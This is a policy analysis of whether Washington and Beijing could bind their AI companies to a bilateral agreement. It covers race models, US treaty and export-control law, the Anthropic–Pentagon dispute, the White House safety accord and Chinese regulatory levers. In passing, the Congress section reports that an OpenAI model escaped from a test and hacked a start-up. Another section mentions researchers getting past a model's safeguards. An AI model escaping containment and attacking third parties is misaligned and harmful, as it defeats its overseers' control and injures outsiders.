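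Companies do not count as independent players if their government is able and willing to punish them. A US–China bargain could therefore cover many regulated companies and still have only two players. Whether either government could impose such a penalty is a separate question.

Washington would also have to remain willing to punish American labs for the sake of an agreement with Beijing, and it would presumably stop if it no longer valued the agreement. Oye suggests that leaders in their final term care less about the future than those who expect to face re-election. Trump is in his final term, while Xi has had no term limit since 2018, so they may differ in how much they care about the future.

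### Domestic vetoes and small groups

Companies that could not defy an agreement might still prevent one. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader at an international negotiation as playing two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with people at home. The leader needs the approval of people at home, either in a formal vote or because the agreement won't work without their support. One of Putnam's cases is the Treaty of Versailles, which Woodrow Wilson negotiated and the Senate rejected. A little over a third of senators can still block a treaty, and AI companies can lobby them to do so.

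Putnam also distinguishes deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader signs in good faith and then can't carry out the agreement. The other government may have trouble telling them apart. If an American lab broke a limit and Washington did nothing, Beijing would have to guess whether Trump had been unable to stop the lab or hadn't tried.

Divisions at home can also help a negotiator. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argues that the deal was possible because a faction in each government already wanted what other countries were asking for. A lab that wanted stricter testing for the whole industry might help Trump in the same way.

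Domestic actors sometimes deal with foreign governments directly. In 1968, Nixon's presidential campaign secretly encouraged South Vietnam to stay away from the Vietnam peace talks. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on those talks to challenge Putnam's theory. A chip company with customers in both the United States and China could press both governments at once. A simple model of two leaders, each with a separate home audience, leaves out this kind of pressure.

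A different objection is that an agreement may not need everyone. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in the 1980s that a small group of states could be enough to sustain cooperation. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that some subgroup may gain enough from its own efforts to go ahead even if the rest do nothing. In Barrett's model, suppose each contribution has a cost of 5 to the country making it and a benefit of 1 to every country. If six of twelve countries contributed, each of the six would have a net gain of 1, while each of the others would gain 6. The contributors could not punish the others by quitting without losing their own gain, but they might reasonably accept the unfairness.

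For a cap on training runs, the United States and China could be such a subgroup, since they have most of the world's AI compute. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights has no such subgroup. Oye draws a similar contrast between trade deals and embargoes. A country can open its market to one partner without including others, but an embargo on a critical technology can fail if a single supplier breaks it. He also warns that deals among a few states tend to leave other states worse off, and that those states may then try to undermine the deals.

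### A race with no agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how safely AI developers act when they have no agreement. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

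A team's "enmity", *e*, determines how much it minds losing, from 0, where it is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Enmity and the number of teams appear only multiplied together, so halving the enmity does exactly as much good as halving the number of teams. The formulas are more complicated when the teams know more. With μ at 2, so that the range of possible capability counts for twice as much as giving up all precautions, they give these probabilities of disaster:

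| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger in every row. But when everyone's capability is known, halving the enmity among five teams cuts the danger from 67 to 45 per cent, almost as much as reducing the number of teams to two, which cuts it to 42 per cent. This is encouraging for diplomacy, because two governments may find it easier to make a race less hostile than to close or merge the companies in it.

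Extra teams can also make a disaster less likely, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. People may also take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind in a simplified race pushed human participants towards unsafe development.

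These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, a single moment of danger and equal enmity among all the teams. It is also a static game, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so teams cannot reward or punish a rival later. Real labs release new models every few months and can respond to what their competitors do.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. In their model, a leading team that knows its closest rival is far behind can be careful, but one that knows the rival is close will cut its precautions to stay ahead. The teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is. This is not necessarily an argument against inspections, on which arms control often relies. The teams in the model have made no promises, so they learn only how capable their rivals are, not whether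 they are keeping an agreement. An inspector who confirmed that a lab had carried out its safety tests, without revealing how good its model was, would avoid most of the problem.

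## Could Washington bind the American companies?

Signing an agreement with China would give the president little new power over American labs. His options against a lab that broke the agreement would depend on the kind of promise he made and whether Congress had passed a law to back it.

### From a promise abroad to a duty at home

A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. Presidents can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, as Nixon did for the 1972 limits on missile launchers. They can also reach a political understanding, which has no legal force. Barack Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and Trump withdrew from it three years later. Everything that Trump and Xi have announced on AI in 2026 seems to be of this kind.

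Trump might not be free to choose the easiest route, because an arms control statute bars a president from obliging the United States to limit its "armed forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. A commercial AI model might count as an armament. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

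Even a treaty may place no duty on a company, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. It ordered a review of their cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, one of the 51, and the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The majority accepted that the United States had a duty under international law to obey the judgment. But it held that the treaties behind the judgment were not "self-executing", meaning that American courts could not enforce them until Congress passed a statute, and that the president could not make them enforceable on his own.

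Suppose the Senate approved a treaty in which each country promised to stop its companies from training models above a certain size. Under *Medellín*, OpenAI could probably still train larger models until Congress passed a law against it, even though the first such training run would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the next step, the implementing law. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly said it meant the act to cover such a local crime. The other three had constitutional objections, which the majority avoided.

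*Bond* is probably not much of an obstacle for frontier AI. Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty, and a model that cost billions of dollars to train and is sold in every state is plainly part of that commerce. The case matters mostly for how Congress drafts the law. A judge might read a vague ban on "dangerous AI" narrowly, but would have less room to do so if the act specified a compute threshold and a duty.

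A president who did not want to wait for Congress would need authority from an existing law. Harry Truman acted without such authority in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them.

### What existing laws could compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. It lets the government put its own orders at the front of a company's queue, allocate scarce materials and demand information from industry. Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement but left the government's power under the Act intact.

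The act was written to make companies produce things, but most limits on AI would require them to stop. A government lawyer might argue that it allows the president to deprive a training run of scarce chips by sending them elsewhere, but that would be a strange use of the act. The criminal penalty is also light, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In the price-fixing model, the fines that would deter a lab were more than half of the whole prize, though an executive would presumably worry more about the year in prison than the $10,000.

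Under emergency economic powers dating from 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. He could probably use these powers to stop an American cloud company from renting chips to a Chinese lab. Stopping an American lab from training a model in Texas would be much harder, although Gulf funds have invested in several labs and a determined lawyer might argue that this gives foreigners an interest. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies another obstacle. An amendment protects "informational materials" from these powers, and it might cover a model and its answers.

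That leaves procurement, where the government acts as a customer, and export controls. The government used both against Anthropic in 2026.

| Power | Reporting | A delayed release | A halted training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful; perhaps indirectly, by sending chips elsewhere |
| Emergency economic powers | On dealings with foreigners | Doubtful, and only for foreign users | Only with a foreign interest, and doubtful even then |
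| Procurement | From suppliers | As a contract term | As a contract term, which a lab can refuse |
| Export controls | As a condition of a licence | Yes in practice, on disputed legal ground | No, but a lab might lose the help of its foreign staff |

### The Pentagon as a customer

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

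Judge Rita Lin described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to drop the last two restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

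On 27 August Lin ruled these measures were unlawful. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech, and that they had denied it a fair process. She also said the department was free to choose its suppliers.

A month later the government won a parallel case, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the department had ample reason to see Claude's restrictions as a security risk in its own systems and those of its contractors. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News reports in *Federal appeals court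 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Together, the two rulings let the government stop buying from a lab and keep its products out of military systems, but they don't let it cut the lab off from the rest of the economy for its opinions. Neither ruling made Anthropic remove a restriction. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, whose leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If Washington wrote the terms of an agreement with China into its AI contracts, a lab that disliked them could afford to give up the contracts.

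For limits on military use, though, procurement may be enough, because the Pentagon has many other suppliers. Engadget's *Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and NVIDIA will provide AI tech to Pentagon* lists those three and Reflection AI, a start-up, as having accepted "lawful operational use" on classified networks, after similar deals with xAI, OpenAI and Google. Having many labs makes it easier for a customer to impose its terms, although it also makes a cap on training harder to enforce.

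### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Fable 5 was a public version with stronger safeguards. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

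Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the flaw opened the way to a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied with the government's directive, but said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

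The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters, unlike licence applications, don't need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). That makes them faster, which would help in enforcing an agreement. The lack of a published standard is a drawback, because neither a lab nor a Chinese official could tell in advance what would trigger a letter.

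The letter's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two authorities in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to foreigners from all countries.

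A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. The export control bureau itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked this power.

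The government has some replies. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks its authority is at least plausible, because an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review article says Commerce is likely to argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers, but that this probably wouldn't be enough. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued within two weeks.

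The Commerce Department restored selected partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to search proactively for security flaws, help write standards for later models and tell officials about any malicious use it found. No statute required these promises, and the department may not have had the power it used to obtain them.

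This is the best evidence that Washington can delay a release. It did so within hours, even though the company disagreed and had hundreds of millions of users. Export law also carries heavier penalties than the Defense Production Act, up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. One of its stated purposes is to fulfil the country's international obligations, so an agreement with Beijing might strengthen the government's case in court.

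But the controls covered only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, and Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider checking users' nationality. A lab with reliable checks could obey another such letter and keep selling to Americans. The June letter also did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, although Rozenshtein notes that controls on the weights could shut out foreign researchers the labs depend on.

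### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Ten days before the Fable letter, Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

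The section did not take away powers that the government claimed under other laws, so Commerce could still demand a licence for Fable 5 soon afterwards. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary route. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Such a request is hard to refuse when it comes from an official who has just shut down a competitor's best model.

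Companies also had enough influence over the order's terms to cut the review to a third of its planned length. Earlier drafts had provided for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but called off the signing while executives were on their way to the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played a key role in lobbying him against signing. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* adds that AI companies had called 90 days too burdensome, but that executives at several of the largest also told officials they could not put off an order for ever.

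A 30-day review could be useful in a US–China agreement on testing, since each government could promise to examine its own companies' models before release. But Beijing would need to know what the American review involved. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the White House to publish its framework so that Congress could see it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

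### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington began, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and set up an independent board committee to oversee all this.

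The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. The six firms already followed several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). If a signatory advertised its audits to customers and then skipped them, the Federal Trade Commission could still sue it, but only for the deceptive advertising.

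Dates were set for the promises on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying the case against Anthropic.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
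| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every date on the list without an auditor having examined any models.

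Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. Amazon's absence matters more, because it makes Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and rents computing power to other labs. It also reportedly alerted the government to the flaw in Fable 5. If an agreement about publishing dangerous weights relied on the accord, it would leave out Amazon, the most important American developer for it to cover.

The accord might still become a starting point for implementing an agreement domestically. Its text allows that the government may eventually turn the measures into law, and verification would require outside auditors, among other things. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, though antitrust law limits how far competitors can agree to hold back. None of the four layers currently limits what a company may train or release.

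### Money, dependence and the new Congress

Companies would also try to shape any law that Congress wrote, and they disagree about what it should contain. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a rival group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. Anthropic objected to the Fable letter in its June statement, but also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. Putnam thought this kind of domestic split could help a negotiator.

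The government's dependence on the labs gives them another kind of influence. The Department of War was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic soon after declaring it a risk to national security, and by August officials were discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work. The Cairo Review article predicts that this dependence will bring "soft nationalisation", growing state control over the labs without a change of ownership. That may be right, but a government that relies on a model for its own cyber operations will also be reluctant to limit the next one, because it would lose some of its own capability.

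Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Some members of both parties already wanted legislation. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked a start-up, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes. At Kessler's hearing, Democrats complained about government by private letter, and a Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

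Some members of Congress who want a law on AI, and would vote for compulsory testing, might oppose carrying out a cap that Trump had negotiated with Xi. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. The White House (2026) has proposed a legislative framework that would create no new regulator and would override state laws on AI. A treaty would need both Republican and Democratic votes.

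### Missing law or missing will?

Washington already has the legal power to impose some kinds of rule. Trump can order the armed forces to keep a human in charge of military decisions and can write the same condition into military contracts. He could also issue an executive order restoring the reporting that Biden made compulsory under the Defense Production Act. So far he has lacked the will to do so, since he abolished the requirement himself.

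The government has shown that it can delay a release, but a lab that stood to lose billions of dollars from a long delay would have good reason to challenge the government's legal authority in court. Anthropic had less reason to fight because it expected to settle the matter quickly, and it did. The government's willingness to impose the delay was also short-lived, as the commerce secretary imposed the licence requirement by letter and dropped it 18 days later. A requirement that can be dropped so easily would not reassure a Chinese negotiator for long.

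No existing statute clearly lets a president stop an American company from training a model in the United States on its own chips, with American staff and money. Congress could pass one, and *Medellín* and *Bond* suggest that it should say exactly whom it binds and what it requires of them. A cap on training therefore depends on the will of Congress, not the president. If Trump wanted to offer Xi something this winter that he could deliver without Congress, he could promise that American labs would report their largest training runs. He could probably also promise a short review before release, provided that no lab took him to court.

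## Could Beijing bind the Chinese companies?

Xi would face fewer legal obstacles than Trump if he made the same promise. The Communist Party controls the legislature that would ratify a treaty, and no Chinese court would tell him, as the US Supreme Court told Bush in *Medellín*, that he needed another law to make the treaty binding at home. But Xi's power over Chinese companies would help Washington little unless he used it and American officials could tell that he had.

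### Who owns the Chinese developers?

Private shareholders own most of the leading Chinese developers, often alongside state investors. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, is unlisted and has said that global investors hold about 60 per cent of it. The best-known start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai began at Tsinghua University, and its investors include local government funds. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

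Tencent and Alibaba also develop their own models and rent out computing power, and between them they have invested in all four start-ups. Beijing may therefore have to persuade fewer companies than there are labs. Even if a minority investor can't stop a training run, it can refuse to fund the next one.

The parent companies of Alibaba and ByteDance are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. This gives them little protection from Beijing, because they need Chinese licences to operate in China and much of their staff is there. As with Boeing, control over decisions matters more than legal ownership. In 2021 state investors bought just 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave them the right to appoint a director.

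### From a filing to an order

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government can influence a private lab in so many ways that it has little need to seize one. The table lists the main methods, roughly from mildest to most forceful, although a severe data review can hurt a company more than a lost contract.

| Instrument | What officials can do | Possible use in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model filing and registration | Keep a model from the Chinese public until it passes an assessment | Tests before release |
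| Security and data reviews | Investigate a company, suspend its apps and fine it | A penalty for hiding information |
| Party channels | Pass on priorities through party branches inside the company | Early notice of a lab's plans |
| Allocation of compute | Direct state-backed data centres towards some labs and away from others | Depriving a forbidden training run of chips |
| State purchasing | Set conditions for selling to ministries and state-owned companies | Limits on how customers use a model |
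| Investment rules | Block foreign buyers and investors | Stopping a lab from escaping by moving abroad |
| Direct instruction | Tell a company to stop | Any limit, at short notice |

The filing rules, in force since August 2023, are the closest thing China has to a licence for AI models. Before a company offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion, it must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns what the model will write about politics. Officials could add tests for hacking or biology without building a new system. But the rules exempt models that aren't offered to the public, so a lab could train a very large model for its own researchers without filing.

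The same regulator can move quickly when it wants to. It opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after Didi began trading in New York in June 2021, and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. In November 2020, financial regulators halted a share sale by Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before it was due to take place. The sale would have been the largest in history. In the price-fixing model, a fine of most of the prize was enough to deter even an impatient lab, and Ant lost the whole prize, at least for the time being.

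The case closest to frontier AI arose under the investment rules and involved a company that had already left China. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Beijing would presumably have much less hold over founders who had never worked in China.

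Even in China, a ban does not always reach everyone. After Beijing outlawed Bitcoin mining in 2021, researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer. By January 2022 it was back to about 21 per cent, apparently because some operators had gone underground. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, since it needs thousands of scarce chips working together and engineers who are well known in the industry. Beijing could probably bind the ten or so companies that matter for a cap on training, but it would be less certain to reach a small developer that modified someone else's published model.

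### What changed between July and October

The best recent test of Beijing's hold on its AI companies began in roughly the month before 8 July, when officials met privately with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters reported the meetings in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered both closed and open-weight models. One of Reuters' sources said officials had also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal proprietary AI technology, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

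Chinese legal experts had discussed a more detailed scheme in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, while more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or not be released to the public at all. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that officials asked the industry whether to stop foreign manufacturers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, from making advanced chips to Chinese designs.

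On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a milder proposal, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's export catalogue. When it revised the catalogue last year, the commerce ministry explained that companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence to export "restricted" ones (商务部, 2025).

The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. Biden's reporting rule, since revoked, also used the 10²⁶ figure. Because officials in both countries have already chosen it, it would be a reasonable threshold for negotiators to consider.

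*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten, so it would meet the draft's test of ability. Models trained on what the government classes as "important data" would also need a licence, whatever their size. The outright prohibitions cover models trained on "core data", high-performance agents built mainly for defence or other sensitive state work, and AI that writes and alters malicious code.

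The draft would change very little for most foreign customers. It does not cover technology that is already public, such as the weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or access through apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's machines. A company that wanted to publish a restricted model in future would get an automatic licence, and the commerce ministry expects such exports to go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them, according to its answers in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft would affect a company like Baidu, which would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0, a closed model above the size threshold, on a foreign customer's machines.

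These licences and prohibitions are still proposals. The public had until 15 November to comment, and there was no sign of a final version in early December. But a separate registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. The announcement, by 商务部 (2026) and the science ministry, requires a company to register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad or lets it come under foreign control. The company must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and for roughly how much money, but the rule does not mention approval. Companies have to judge for themselves whether the rule applies.

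DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that both had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (quoted by Stan). Reuters described this as winning state approval, in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The difference between registration and approval may matter little in practice, since few Chinese companies would go ahead after an official had objected. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax registered some recent models and some forthcoming ones, for both open release and overseas licensing. It is less clear which models DeepSeek registered.

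So the Chinese government now learns of at least some models before release, which is also the aim of the voluntary American review. The Chinese rule is compulsory but collects only paperwork, whereas the American review gives officials the model itself. An agreement on testing would need to require companies to give officials their models.

The companies seem to have influenced the draft. The ministry says it listened to the main firms before publishing, and the terms are easier on them than the ideas from the summer. Companies would automatically get licences for open releases. They would also get them automatically for sending chip designs to foreign factories, which officials had considered stopping. American companies had influenced Trump's executive order in much the same way. But Beijing may have had its own reasons to go easy, because Chinese chip designers still depend on foreign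 factories.

All these measures concern technology that leaves China. The draft would not stop Alibaba from training a model ten times larger and selling it to Chinese customers. The government has shown it can make leading companies report an export, but it hasn't yet tried to make them limit their training.

### Why Beijing would rather steer

Beijing has good reasons not to push its companies too hard. The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control" in which the government can compel a lab to cooperate, but compulsion doesn't produce good models. The leading labs need elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A state-run lab might lose its best researchers and spend its time answering to officials, and extra state compute would not necessarily make up for that.

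China faced this problem before, when its campaign against internet companies, which began with Ant, helped cut their market value by more than $1 trillion. The government later had to reassure entrepreneurs that it still wanted them, partly through a 2025 law to promote the private economy.

Some of the newer controls could also drive people away. According to The Straits Times, China has expanded travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms, and investigators have been looking at start-ups that moved abroad. These measures may keep current engineers in China, but a Chinese student finishing a doctorate in California might see them as a reason to stay there, and a founder who remembers Manus might register the next company in Singapore from the start.

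China would also lose foreign users if its officials began to refuse licences. After Washington cut off access to Fable 5, Chinese open-weight models became more attractive to customers abroad, who could run them without worrying that American officials would withdraw access. The Cairo Review expects more governments and companies to adopt them for this reason. The commerce ministry has also promised easier technology exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025. Those countries would be unlikely to welcome a deal between Beijing and Washington to keep the best models from them.

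An article in the Cairo Review argues that Beijing would turn to harsher measures only in unusual circumstances. Possible triggers include an indispensable lab resisting guidance, a model causing a serious cyber or biological incident, a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, and Chinese labs' dependence on data centres abroad. Even then, the article predicts stricter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal seizure. A promise to the United States is not among these triggers and would probably be a weaker motive than any of them, because Xi would be asking his companies to make sacrifices for an agreement with the country that restricts their supply of chips.

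### Would China sign and let its companies cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American law to hold American companies to the rules, more or less, while Chinese Communist Party members "will ensure that such regulations are not obeyed in China". They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet record on arms treaties. They add that China is behind in models and chips, and so gains from anything that slows everyone else.

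This argument assumes that Beijing firmly controls its companies. If party members can make a company ignore a rule, they can presumably also make it obey one. So Dodge and Hochberg accept that Beijing is able to bind its companies but doubt that it is willing to.

An earlier promise on hacking gives Dodge and Hochberg's view some support. In 2015 Xi promised Obama that the Chinese government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, though the decline had begun earlier. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign that had allegedly continued into that year. According to the indictment, the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted together with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges. If they are true,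 a Chinese agency used a private company to break Xi's promise.

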